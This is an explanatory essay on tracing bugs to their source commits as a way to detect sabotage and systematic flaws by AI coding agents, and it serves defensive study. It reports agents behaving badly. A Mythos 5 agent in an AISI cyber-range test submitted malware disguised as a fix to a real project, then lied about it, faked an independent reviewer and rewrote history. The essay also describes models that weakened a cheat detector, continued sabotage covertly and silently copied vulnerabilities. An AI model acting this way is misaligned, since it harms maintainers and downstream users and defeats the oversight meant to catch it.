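# Tracing Bugs to Their Source as a Way to Detect Sabotage and Flawed Code by AI Coding Agents

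## How a bug is traced to a commit, and why that might expose a harmful agent

Bug tracing means starting from the fix for a bug and working back through the project's history to the change that caused it. Programmers do this by hand to learn how code went wrong. Researchers have automated it since 2005, when Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published the method known as SZZ, after their initials. Risse and Böhme (2026) explain in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* that tracing is useful in practice because a team that knows when a security flaw entered the code also knows which versions of the program contain it.

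A coding agent is an AI system that edits a project's files, runs commands and submits changes with little or no step-by-step direction. Some of those changes do harm, whether by mistake, out of habit or on purpose. If tracing can link failures to the changes that caused them, it might also show which agents cause failures repeatedly, and perhaps which do so deliberately.

*GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that in September 2026 agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the changes that people and agents proposed on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, up from 17% in March. That figure counts proposals rather than lines of code, and it is a minimum, because GitHub can count only the agents it detects. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) points out that most research on agent-written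 code follows the code only until a project accepts it. Acceptance is weak evidence about what will break later.

### One bug, from commit to repair and back

Take an invented project that stores readings from a temperature sensor. One of its files opens with this ten-line function, in the programming language C:

```
 1  /* Return reading number i, or -1 if there is none. */
 2  int get_reading(struct log *log, int i)
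 3  {
 4      int value = -1;
 5
 6      if (i >= 0 && i < log->count)
 7          value = log->items[i];
 8
 9      return value;
10  }
```

Another part of the program supplies a number `i`, and line 7 fetches the reading with that number from a list. Line 6 is a bounds check, which lets line 7 run only if `i` is neither negative nor past the end of the list. C does not do this check automatically, so if the programmer leaves it out and `i` is out of range, the program will try to fetch a reading that does not exist.

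The file belongs to a repository, which GitHub's glossary compares to a project's folder. The repository holds all the project's files and the revision history of each. This history consists of commits, which are recorded sets of changes, each with an author, a date, a short message describing the change and a unique ID. Git is the program that keeps these records, and GitHub is a website built on it. Priya, a developer on the project, wrote the ten lines in February and committed them under an ID that begins 3f9a1c27.

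In June the team asks a coding agent to speed up the code that reads the log. The agent works on a branch, a parallel version of the project in which it can make changes without disturbing the main one. Among other edits it makes a commit, b71e04d9, with the message "Simplify range check". Here is the diff, the line-by-line difference between the file before the commit and the file after it. A minus sign marks a line that the commit removed and a plus sign a line that it added:

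```
-    if (i >= 0 && i < log->count)
+    if (i >= 0)
```

Half of the bounds check has gone. The function still rejects negative numbers, but it now accepts numbers that are too large.

The agent then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to bring its commits into the main version of the project. Other people can normally review the change first, and they can comment on particular lines, ask for changes or approve it. Priya's colleague Tom reads through the diff. The project's automatic tests all pass, because none of them covers a request for a reading past the end of the list, and the new line 6 is shorter and looks tidy. Tom approves the pull request and merges it into the main version.

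Nothing happens for two months. Then, in August, a user asks for reading number 5,000 from a log that holds twelve. Line 6 lets the request through, line 7 reaches into memory that lies outside the list, and the program crashes. Priya investigates, finds the weakened check and repairs it in a commit of her own:

```
-    if (i >= 0)
+    if (i >= 0 && i < log->count)
```

Priya's repair is a fix commit. It is also the starting point for tracing, because the line it removes shows where the fault was. The remaining step is to find out how that line got there, and Git has a command for this, `git blame`, which reports for each line of a file which commit last changed it. Priya runs it on the file as it stood just before the repair. (On the repaired file, the command would attribute line 6 to Priya's own fix.) For lines 4 to 7 the output, with the time of day left out, looks like this:

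```
3f9a1c27 (Priya  2026-02-03  4)      int value = -1;
3f9a1c27 (Priya  2026-02-03  5)
b71e04d9 (agent  2026-06-18  6)      if (i >= 0)
3f9a1c27 (Priya  2026-02-03  7)          value = log->items[i];
```

Line 6 comes from the agent's commit, b71e04d9. That makes b71e04d9 the bug-introducing commit, the one whose change caused the bug that was later fixed. SZZ essentially automates this last step for every fix in a project's history.

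This example is easy to trace because the fix rewrote the same line the agent had rewritten. If the upper limit had been on its own line and the agent had deleted that line, Priya's fix would only add a line. `git blame` would then have nothing to trace, because according to the Git manual it gives no information about deleted lines. Risse and Böhme describe the same difficulty with code that never had a check. Someone who knows what the deleted text looked like can still use another Git command to search the history for the commit that removed it.

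A bug can also be traced to a commit without a fix. Git's debugging guide recommends the command `git bisect` to developers who can reproduce a failure but cannot explain it. The developer gives Git one commit at which the program worked and a later one at which it fails. Git picks a commit halfway between them, the developer tests it, and the result rules out half of the range. Repeating this about ten times is enough to search a thousand commits. The method requires a reliable test for the failure, which old bug reports often do not include.

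### Precision, recall and F1

Tracing can go wrong, so researchers score a method before they rely on it. They run it on an oracle, a set of fixes whose bug-introducing commits they take as known, and compare the commits it reports with those in the oracle.

Suppose the oracle lists ten bug-introducing commits, and the method reports eight commits, six of which are on the list. Precision, the share of reported commits that are correct, is 6 out of 8, or 0.75. Recall, the share of correct commits that the method reports, is 6 out of 10, or 0.60. A wrong report blames a harmless commit, perhaps one in which a colleague only changed the indentation of line 6, while an omission leaves a harmful commit undetected.

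Researchers often want a single number for comparing methods, and the usual choice is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the example this gives 0.90 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a method can't get a good score by neglecting one of them. A method that reports all 1,000 commits in a project with ten culprits has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.01. Its F1 is about 0.02, whereas an ordinary average would give it a score of 0.505.

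Published scores depend on how results are combined across fixes. A bug can have more than one bug-introducing commit, when changes in several places combine to cause it, and a method can report more than one commit for a single fix. Risse and Böhme therefore calculate precision and recall for each fix, average each measure over all the fixes, and compute F1 from the two averages. Suppose the first fix has one bug-introducing commit and the method reports two commits, one of them correct (precision 0.5, recall 1). The second fix has two bug-introducing commits and the method reports only one of them (precision 1, recall 0.5). Both averages are 0.75, and so is F1. Pooling the commits from both fixes would give 2 out of 3 on each measure, or 0.67.

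F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit someone looking for a harmful agent. A company deciding whether to stop using an agent needs high precision, because it would be acting on an accusation. An auditor who plans to read every suspicious commit can tolerate false reports and would care more about recall.

### The argument in six premises

In the invented project, tracing a crash led to an agent. The argument that tracing could link bugs to agents in general, and could expose agents that do harm repeatedly or on purpose, depends on six premises.

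1. Some harmful changes pass review. Tom approved the weakened check, and tracing is only of use because such things happen. If reviewers caught every harmful change before the merge, no harm would reach users and tracing would have nothing to find. Anyone who wanted to know which agents propose harmful changes would do better to study the pull requests that reviewers turned down.

2. Developers later notice the harm and fix it. Tracing starts from a fix, so it cannot reach a flaw that nobody has repaired. A crash is hard to miss, whereas a flaw that quietly lets an outsider read private data may go unnoticed for years. Some flaws also vanish without a fix that anyone could recognise, for instance when a team replaces the whole file for other reasons. If this premise failed for the worst kinds of harm, an agent responsible for them would have a clean record, and the absence of traced bugs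 would be no evidence that the agent was safe.

3. Tracing leads from the fix to the commit that caused the harm. For Priya this took one command and one line of output. Were it to fail often, the record would be wrong in both directions, with harmless commits under suspicion and harmful ones missing. Collecting more fixes would not necessarily help, because a method that makes the same kind of mistake each time will go on blaming the same kind of innocent commit.

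4. Investigators can tie that commit to an agent. In the example the author field reads "agent". Xia and Miller rely on signs of this sort, matching author names, email addresses and signatures against those of known agents. But a developer can also paste an agent's code into a commit under their own name. Without a dependable link, tracing would still find the bad commit, and the project could still learn from it, but nobody could add up one agent's failures or compare them with those of another agent or a person.

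5. Sabotage or a systematic flaw leaves a pattern that ordinary error does not. Sabotage here means a change made in order to cause harm and presented as something else, and a systematic flaw is a harmful error that an agent repeats under recognisable conditions, whether or not anything intended it. The commit b71e04d9 could be either of these, or a plain slip, since "Simplify range check" would be a natural message in all three cases. It would look different beside twenty other commits in which the same agent had weakened checks, all of them in code that handles passwords. If no such pattern exists, or if a careful saboteur can avoid leaving one, tracing could still measure how often an agent's code breaks. It could not say why.

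6. All this happens soon enough and cheaply enough to matter. Two months passed between the agent's merge and the crash, and in that time the same agent might have made hundreds of other changes. Slow evidence would still be useful for research, and for choosing between agents that companies go on offering for a long time. It would not protect the project that suffered the harm. High cost would have a similar effect, by restricting tracing to the few bugs that somebody already thought worth investigating.

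Harmful changes can be lost at each of the first four premises, and the losses multiply. As an invented example, if an agent proposes 100 harmful changes and reviewers stop 50, the other 50 get through. Developers notice and fix 25 of those, tracing finds the right commit for 80% of the fixes, or 20, and the project's records connect 80% of these to the agent. So 16 of the 50 harmful changes that got through end up under the agent's name. That may well be enough to reveal a habit, since a habit can be seen in a sample. A single planted flaw is harder to detect. At the same rates, once past review, it would have about one chance in three of reaching the agent's record, and a saboteur would try to reduce that chance by choosing flaws that developers are unlikely to notice. Even a successful trace would turn up only one bad commit, with no others to compare it with.

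## Mistakes, systematic flaws and sabotage

When Priya traces a crash to an agent's commit, she learns which change caused it, but not whether that change was a mistake, a systematic flaw or sabotage. The fifth premise depends on distinguishing these three.

An ordinary defect is an unintended error with no pattern beyond the usual rate of mistakes. For example, both human programmers and agents sometimes forget a bounds check.

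A systematic flaw recurs under recognisable conditions. For example, it might recur in code that handles uploaded files, or in projects that already contain the same error. Someone who knows these conditions can predict roughly where the flaw will appear next.

Sabotage requires both a harmful purpose and a disguise. If an agent deleted a check with the commit message "Remove range check so that the program crashes", the harm would be deliberate but not disguised, and Tom would reject the change. Harm need not be the final goal. If a thief weakens a login check to get the data behind it, the change is still sabotage because its purpose was to create the weakness.

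The categories can overlap because whether a flaw is intentional is separate from whether it recurs. An agent that deliberately weakened checks wherever it found passwords would be committing sabotage and would also have a systematic flaw. If it did this only once, it would still be sabotage but not a systematic flaw.

Philosophers dispute whether a language model can intend anything, but to sort commits we only need to know whether the harm was part of the agent's reason for choosing the change. In principle, one can test this by asking what the agent would have done if the change could not have caused that harm. A careless agent would probably have written the same line, since the harm played no part in its choice, while a saboteur would have looked for another way to do the damage.

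If a harmful change was intentional, the intent may not have been the agent's. A user can ask for a hidden weakness and submit the result as ordinary work, much as the human contributor behind the XZ Utils backdoor did without an agent. In a prompt injection, an outside attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a bug report, and the agent follows them even though the user wanted honest work. The model may also have chosen the harmful change when nobody had asked for it, and only this case is direct evidence that it will sabotage code of its own accord. The right response differs in each case. Banning the agent does little to stop a malicious user, who can switch to another one, and a project that has suffered a prompt injection needs to control what its agents read.

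### Two identical diffs

In a hypothetical case, two agents work on separate copies of Priya's project with the same request to speed up the code. Both remove the upper limit from line 6 and write the message "Simplify range check". The first agent saw that several places in the program check the number before calling the function, but overlooked one that doesn't. The second worked out that a number past the end of the list will make the program read memory it should not touch. It removed the limit to cause this, and chose a dull message so that Tom wouldn't look closely.

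The two diffs are identical. The same tests pass, the same crash follows in August, Priya writes the same fix and `git blame` prints the same line. If the two commits also had the same author, times and earlier history, Git would give them the same ID, because it computes the ID from the commit's contents. A more accurate version of SZZ would not help, because no method can distinguish the two cases from the commit alone.

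An investigator has to look at the evidence around the commit, some of which is in the repository or on GitHub. If the second agent had also deleted a test for out-of-range requests, an accidental mistake would be a less plausible explanation. The discussion under the pull request may show how the author reacted to questions, and the agent's other commits may contain the same "simplification". If an attacker planted instructions for the agent, they may still be in a file or a bug report.

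Other evidence is normally outside the repository: the user's request, the web pages the agent read, the commands it ran and the reasoning it wrote down. Whoever runs the agent may have kept these, but a maintainer who receives a pull request from a stranger usually has none of them.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates advanced AI models, produced a real case in which both kinds of evidence survived. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise on two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to break into to find a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions AISI counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6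 Sol took the other two in a single run.

The most serious sequence of events began with a mistaken identification. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), a Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for anything connected to the exercise and found a repository whose name matched a keyword from its theme. That led the agent to a second developer, whose email domain also appeared in network records on the agent's machine. Neither developer had anything to do with AISI, but the agent planned to slip malicious code into one developer's software, reasoning that an automatic update would carry it to a machine inside the range.

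It then opened a pull request to the project, myNetwork. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), gives the pull request's title as "Fix crash by adding fallback". The pull request did contain a working bug fix, but it also contained a dropper, a piece of code that installs malicious software. According to The Hacker News, merging it would have compromised anyone developing the project and, through its releases, anyone who later downloaded the installer.

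SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a bystander, Sinan Can Demir, stopped the attack. Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, publicly warned the maintainer that the pull request contained malware. The agent denied it, altered the code and kept pressing for a merge. It also used a second account to pose as a satisfied user who had independently reviewed the change. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request.

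AISI found out another way, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine on 28 July through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff checked the agent's activity, found the pull request and shut down every run within an hour of the alert. By then, according to The Hacker News, the agent had spent 34 hours on the attempt. AISI has found no evidence that this caused real-world harm, although according to Willison's diagram, the agent briefly had access to a sandbox where a suspicious user was testing its code.

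Bug tracing could not have played a part here, because the code never entered the project and nobody had to fix it. The case is still useful because it shows what evidence of intent looks like. When Demir challenged the agent, it claimed, among other things, that the malicious code was an accidental leftover from private testing. This is the innocent explanation from the example of the two identical diffs, and the code alone might not have refuted it. The agent's conduct did, because an honest contributor who had left something in by accident would have no reason to invent a second reviewer. AISI's logs contain even stronger evidence, a summary of the model's reasoning in which it times the second account's comment so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

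Demir and the maintainer could not see those logs. Even the public evidence was fragile, since the agent rewrote its branch's history to remove the earlier version of the code. If the maintainer had then merged the branch, the project's history would have contained the rewritten version.

### What the agent was trying to do

No user had asked for deception in the July test, and AISI reports no attacker who planted instructions. AISI concludes that the agent acted this way to complete its task. The conditions were unusual, however, because AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. It also had not told the agents to stay away from real people.

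Some of the tasks were also misconfigured. According to SC Media, agents on the harder range received the prompt written for the easier one. AISI says that in a number of runs this led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. The misconfiguration can't fully explain the behavior, because in some runs agents did the same even with the instructions they needed. AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions. At the time of its report, it could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

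Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined that last question in a follow-up study at the institute, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. When a task runs long, the agent's software summarises the agent's earlier work. They took the summary from just before the malicious pull request and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model carry on, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the situation.

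With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The model's arguments for treating the maintainer as simulated were often poor. In 90% of its answers it cited a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, although many real developers keep one. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They describe this as "motivated reasoning", probably driven by the goal of finishing the task. They warn that their evidence consists largely of the model's own reasoning and answers, which are hard to verify.

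The pull request was sabotage under the definition above, however one interprets these findings, because the agent wrote the dropper to take control of other people's machines and presented it as a bug fix. Whether the agent meant to harm real people is a separate question, and its answers when asked conflict with its actions.

### Flaws that agents copy

Systematic flaws can arise without anyone intending harm. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, explained that the model can produce insecure code because it can pick up "bad habits" from insecure code in its training data. Agents can also pick them up from the project they are working on.

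Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this in two experiments in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. In the first, an agent had to write the backend (server-side code) for 24 web applications in each of four programming frameworks, for a total of 96 tasks. It worked in a repository that already held other finished applications, which it did not need for the task. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each of these neighbours, then attacked the agent's code to test its security. Compared with an empty repository, the share of results that were both correct and secure fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points with insecure neighbours and rose by an average of 4.4 points with secure ones.

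The second experiment used real C and C++ projects and found a much larger effect. The researchers chose 20 places where a project once had a memory-safety bug, the category that includes Priya's missing bounds check. They removed the code at each place and asked the agent to rewrite it from a short description. Each task had two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The researchers scored each result by compiling the project and running it on an input known to trigger the original bug. Across five models, the share of secure results was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

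Nothing else differed between the two versions, so the surrounding code must have caused the gap. The size of the gap is not a reliable estimate for everyday work, though, because the researchers used only tasks for which similar code existed elsewhere in the project. Their automatic search found such code for 253 of 804 bugs.

This is a systematic flaw rather than a generally higher rate of error because the effect is specific. In the web experiment, neighbours whose weaknesses could not apply to the new application made little difference, and the flaws that agents introduced were mostly of the same class as those already present. Instructions changed the strength of the effect but did not remove it. In the C and C++ tasks, telling agents to follow the project's style widened the gap, and warning them not to copy bugs narrowed it. When given a general reminder about security, GPT-5.6 Sol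 produced secure code every time in the secure projects and 68% of the time in the insecure ones.

Sun and colleagues also asked three of the models, after they had written vulnerable code, whether it contained any bugs. On average, the models identified the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, the models cited another place in the project with a similar weakness in 76.5% of their explanations. Without such questions, three of the five models never warned the user of a problem in their final message, and the one that warned most often did so in only 11.8% of its vulnerable results.

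The test of intent from the start of this section suggests that the agent was not sabotaging the code, although it looks suspicious when an agent can name the flaw in its own code and submits it without comment. When the researchers made the similar code secure, many of the flaws disappeared, so that example explains the agent's choice better than a wish to do harm does. The review question also came after the work was done, so a correct answer does not mean that the model had noticed the flaw while writing.

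An attacker could still exploit the agents' habit of copying insecure code. Sun and colleagues did not test deliberate planting, but they point out that it would use the same mechanism, because one insecure function, placed where agents will find it, can serve as a template for many more. Tracing the copies would lead to the agents' commits, but the attacker's commit would not be identified until somebody found and fixed the original function too.

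### Triggers in the prompt and in training

The wording of a user's request may also trigger a flaw. *The Language of Security* (2026) reports that particular elements of a prompt, and their position in it, significantly affected how likely open models were to write insecure code.

In *CrowdStrike Researchers Identify Hidden Vulnerabilities in AI-Coded Software* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested how DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, responded to programming requests that mentioned topics the Chinese government regards as sensitive. The model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without such a mention and in about 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial site in Tibet. A deliberate trap would produce this pattern, but CrowdStrike thought it more plausible that the model's political training had an unintended side effect.

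These two kinds of systematic flaw would look different to someone tracing bugs. The condition Sun and colleagues found is visible in the repository, where an investigator can look for older code with the same weakness. But a prompt is not part of a commit unless somebody chooses to record it, so a flaw that depends on one word in the request would look like scattered, ordinary defects to an investigator who had only the project's history.

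Training can produce deliberate sabotage as well as habitual flaws. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) studied a model that had learned during training to cheat on programming tasks by satisfying the automatic grader without doing the work. Nobody had trained it to sabotage anything, but when the Anthropic researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting that kind of cheating, in 12% of attempts it tried to make the tool less effective. This was sabotage because the change was meant to do harm, and it followed a pattern because the trigger was work that might expose the model's own cheating.

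Whether a model sabotages a task can also depend on how the task begins. AISI tested Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, for sabotage, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* summarises the results. The model did not start any sabotage when testers gave it a fresh task. When they placed it partway through a course of action already heading towards sabotage, it continued twice as often as its predecessors, and in most of those cases it did so covertly. Agents on long projects routinely take over work from earlier sessions, so a good record on fresh tasks may be a poor guide to how they will act when that work is already heading towards sabotage.

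### One act and a tendency

Catching an agent in one act of sabotage shows that sabotage can happen, but not how often the agent does it. Estimating that tendency takes many comparable observations across a range of circumstances.

In the July incident, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (about 3%). These percentages may not reflect the two models' rates, because nothing in AISI's technical report establishes that the models ran under matching conditions, as The Hacker News notes. The runs also weren't independent. AISI found that one agent had left accounts and instructions on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, and that later agents found and used them.

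To measure this tendency, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security challenges in which an agent could be tempted to attack an uninvolved third party, and ran eight models through them several times. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did it. The behaviour in July was therefore not a one-off, at least for agents working on security challenges.

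The low rates are harder to interpret than the high ones. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mainly reasoned that the attack faced practical obstacles, so an easier target might have produced a different result. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that they were in an alignment test, and the researchers could not tell whether the models had improved or had only recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

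An investigator who has only a project's history can't rerun the agent 100 times and must estimate its tendency from the existing commits. At the rates GPT-5.6 Sol showed in the C and C++ tasks, about two of 20 pieces of code written in secure surroundings would fail, compared with about twelve of 20 written in insecure surroundings. Any single failure could have come from either group. To see the difference, the investigator has to sort the commits by the right condition and also count the ones that caused no trouble, which tracing doesn't supply.

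Detecting rare sabotage takes far more commits. Suppose that an agent plants a flaw in one of every 1,000 commits that a project accepts, independently each time. Even if every planted flaw were eventually discovered, an investigator would have a 37% chance of finding none in 1,000 commits, and would need about 3,000 commits to reduce that chance to 5%. In the invented example of the six premises, only 32% of the harmful changes that passed review were attributed to the agent. At that rate, the investigator would need more than 9,000 commits before a clean record was comparably strong evidence against sabotage, and even more if the saboteur chose flaws that nobody was likely to notice.

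## What code review misses

Bug tracing can expose a harmful change only if the change first gets past review. The review miss rate is the share of harmful changes that reviewers see but fail to identify. If reviewers see ten harmful changes and catch seven, their miss rate is 30%.

How often reviewers miss harmful changes is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the harmful changes they saw. Reviewers caught some and developers found others later, but a project's records don't identify the ones that nobody has found yet.

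Researchers can get around this by planting flaws in code and asking people to review it. They then know how many flaws they planted, but the reviewers are usually volunteers who have never seen the code before. A field study instead counts the flaws that escaped review in a real project. The reviewers and the code are real, but the count leaves out flaws that nobody has discovered.

Leaving out flaws that are never found can make the miss rate look much lower than it is. Suppose reviewers catch 60 flaws, developers find another 40 later, and 50 are never found. A field study would count only the first two groups and calculate a miss rate of 40 ÷ (60 + 40), or 40%. Reviewers actually missed 90 of the 150 flaws, so the true rate is 60%.

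The apparent rate also depends on how long the researchers wait. If developers had found only ten of the 90 missed flaws after a month, the apparent rate would have been 10 ÷ 70, or 14%. New code therefore looks better reviewed than old code. Most agent-written code is new, so comparing it with older human code would make the agents look better than they are unless developers had the same amount of time to find flaws in both.

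The miss rate covers only changes that someone reviewed. If agents propose 100 harmful changes, 30 merge without review, and reviewers miss 60% of the other 70, then 72 get through. Even a project with excellent reviewers can accept many harmful changes if they review only some of what it merges.

### Experiments with planted flaws

For an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to read a small web application's code and look for security problems. The application had seven known vulnerabilities, and none of the developers found them all. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so at least some of the difference between reviewers may have come from how readily they reported a problem.

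Those developers knew they were looking for security flaws. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) studied reviewers who had no such hint. They asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays, and told them only that the study was about improving code review.

Each participant saw one of two versions. The first contained an SQL injection, in which a program builds a database query by pasting in text from a user, who can then add their own commands. The second accepted a number from the user without checking its range, so a negative number gave the user an advantage. Both flaws come from trusting input too much, and both are easy to fix. But SQL injection is a well-known attack, whereas reviewers have to work out for themselves what someone could do with a negative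 number. Of the 80 people who saw the SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it, compared with 14 of the 66 (21%) who saw the missing range check.

The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. This helped 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the absence of a range check. Even after this hint, 45 of the 66 people had not noticed that the range check was missing. That check is similar to the bounds check that Tom let the agent weaken.

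*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of an instruction given before the review. The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of website registration code that contained two flaws. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break. One group of 33 got no special instructions, and a group of 41 learned that the researchers were interested in security.

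Across the two flaws, the instruction raised the detection rate from 12% to 54%, or to about four and a half times its original level. The paper says participants who received the instruction were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio.

Two other groups received the same instruction and a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions, including some that did not apply to the code, and the other had seven, all relevant. Neither checklist produced a statistically significant improvement over the instruction alone, although both contained questions that pointed to the planted flaws.

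The table gives the miss rates from both experiments, leaving out the checklist groups and the second look.

| Experiment | Planted flaw | Told to look for security flaws? | Reviewers | Missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braz and colleagues, 2021 | SQL injection | No | 80 | 35% |
| | Missing range check | No | 66 | 79% |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | Password written to a log | No | 33 | 97% |
| | | Yes | 41 | 54% |
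| | MD5 used for passwords | No | 33 | 79% |
| | | Yes | 41 | 39% |

Participants' explanations were roughly of two kinds, concerning either attention or knowledge. Many said they had been looking at structure, readability or correctness. Others didn't know that MD5 was unsafe, and one wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." An instruction can redirect reviewers' attention but can't supply knowledge they lack. Real reviewers may not think of security unprompted either. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), a survey of developers, most respondents did not mention security until the researchers asked about it.

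These are miss rates for one person, and a project can ask several people to review a change. If each reviewer misses a flaw 79% of the time, independently of the others, two reviewers will both miss it 62% of the time, and three will all miss it 49% of the time. Adding reviewers probably helps less than this because reviewers on one team tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge.

I would not carry these percentages over to working projects without a large margin of error.

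The participants did not know the code, had no colleagues to ask and had nothing at stake, all of which would tend to raise the miss rate. But they had one short change to read and were asked to take it seriously, while a maintainer may have a dozen changes waiting.

### Flaws that escaped review in real projects

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied Chromium OS, a large open-source operating system whose developers must have every change reviewed. They searched the comments on 404,878 reviews for 105 keywords, such as "overflow" and "unsafe", then read the promising ones and found 516 reviews in which someone had caught a security flaw. To find reviews in which reviewers had missed one, they traced 239 fixed security bugs back to their source with a modified version of SZZ and checked the results by hand. They found 374 reviews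 in which reviewers had approved a faulty change.

The miss rate of code review can't be calculated by dividing 374 by the total of 890, which gives 42%, because the researchers collected the two groups separately and each search overlooked an unknown number of cases. The first group leaves out flaws that reviewers caught without using any of the keywords, and the second leaves out flaws that nobody has discovered. Medical researchers use the same design, called a case-control study, to compare patients who have a disease with people who don't. It can show how the two groups differ but not how common the disease is.

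What distinguished them here was mainly the type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Faulty coordination of parallel tasks | 109 | 13 |
| Faulty or missing check on input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

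Paul and colleagues suggest that reviewers do well when they can see the problem in a few lines and badly when they need to run the code or understand a larger part of the program. A reviewer can spot a dangerous function on the line that calls it, but to notice a missing check, they have to know where the data comes from and what the rest of the program assumes about it.

Some of the contrast may come from the keyword search. The list included the names of several dangerous functions, so the search was bound to be good at finding reviews that caught them. But the list also included "permission", "privilege" and "authenticate", and the search still found only eight reviews that caught an access control flaw.

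In *Investigating Code Review Quality*, Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues (2015) ran SZZ on a year of changes at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and found that 54% of 28,127 approving reviews had let through a change that later needed a fix.

The 54% is a share of reviews, so it does not give the miss rate, which is the share of flaws that reviewers fail to catch. The researchers did not count the flaws that Mozilla's reviewers caught, so a team that stopped 99 of every 100 flaws could still get a high figure if its developers made enough mistakes. The 54% may also be too high even as a share of reviews. Mozilla's bug tracker holds requests for new features as well as bugs, and the researchers treated every entry as a bug. If a developer rewrote an old line to add a feature, the review that had approved the old line could count as a failure. The researchers could also have missed real failures,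 because they looked for fixes only up to six months after the end of the year they studied.

Neither study reports how often review misses flaws, but both show that serious flaws get past mandatory review by experienced people and that developers later find at least some of them. This supports the first premise of the argument for tracing.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests

The studies so far concern code that people both wrote and reviewed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in fairly popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by other AI agents, and a person visibly took part in the remaining 16%.

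These figures include requests that the projects rejected or left open, so they do not measure how many merged without review. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) covers the same number of agent requests from the same dataset and counts 24,014 merges, which makes it possible to calculate a minimum. Duma and colleagues found a recorded review for only 12,975 requests. Even if all of those merged, 11,039 others must have merged without a recorded review, or 46% of all merges. By the same reasoning, at least 78% of merges had no visible human involvement in the review.

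Duma and colleagues could only count visible review, so they had to treat a pull request as unreviewed if nobody commented on it. Someone may have read the code and approved it without commenting, and the person who ran the agent may have checked its work before the pull request was opened. The data also end in July 2025, and OpenAI's Codex opened 65% of the pull requests, so the averages mostly describe how people used one product in its early months.

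In projects with requests from both agents and humans, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' requests and 30.8% of the humans', so projects don't seem to neglect agents in particular. But among requests that received a review, people handled the review without AI for 25% of those from humans and 8% of those from agents. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed check, which people can give without judging its code. On humans' requests, less than 2% of human comments were such instructions.

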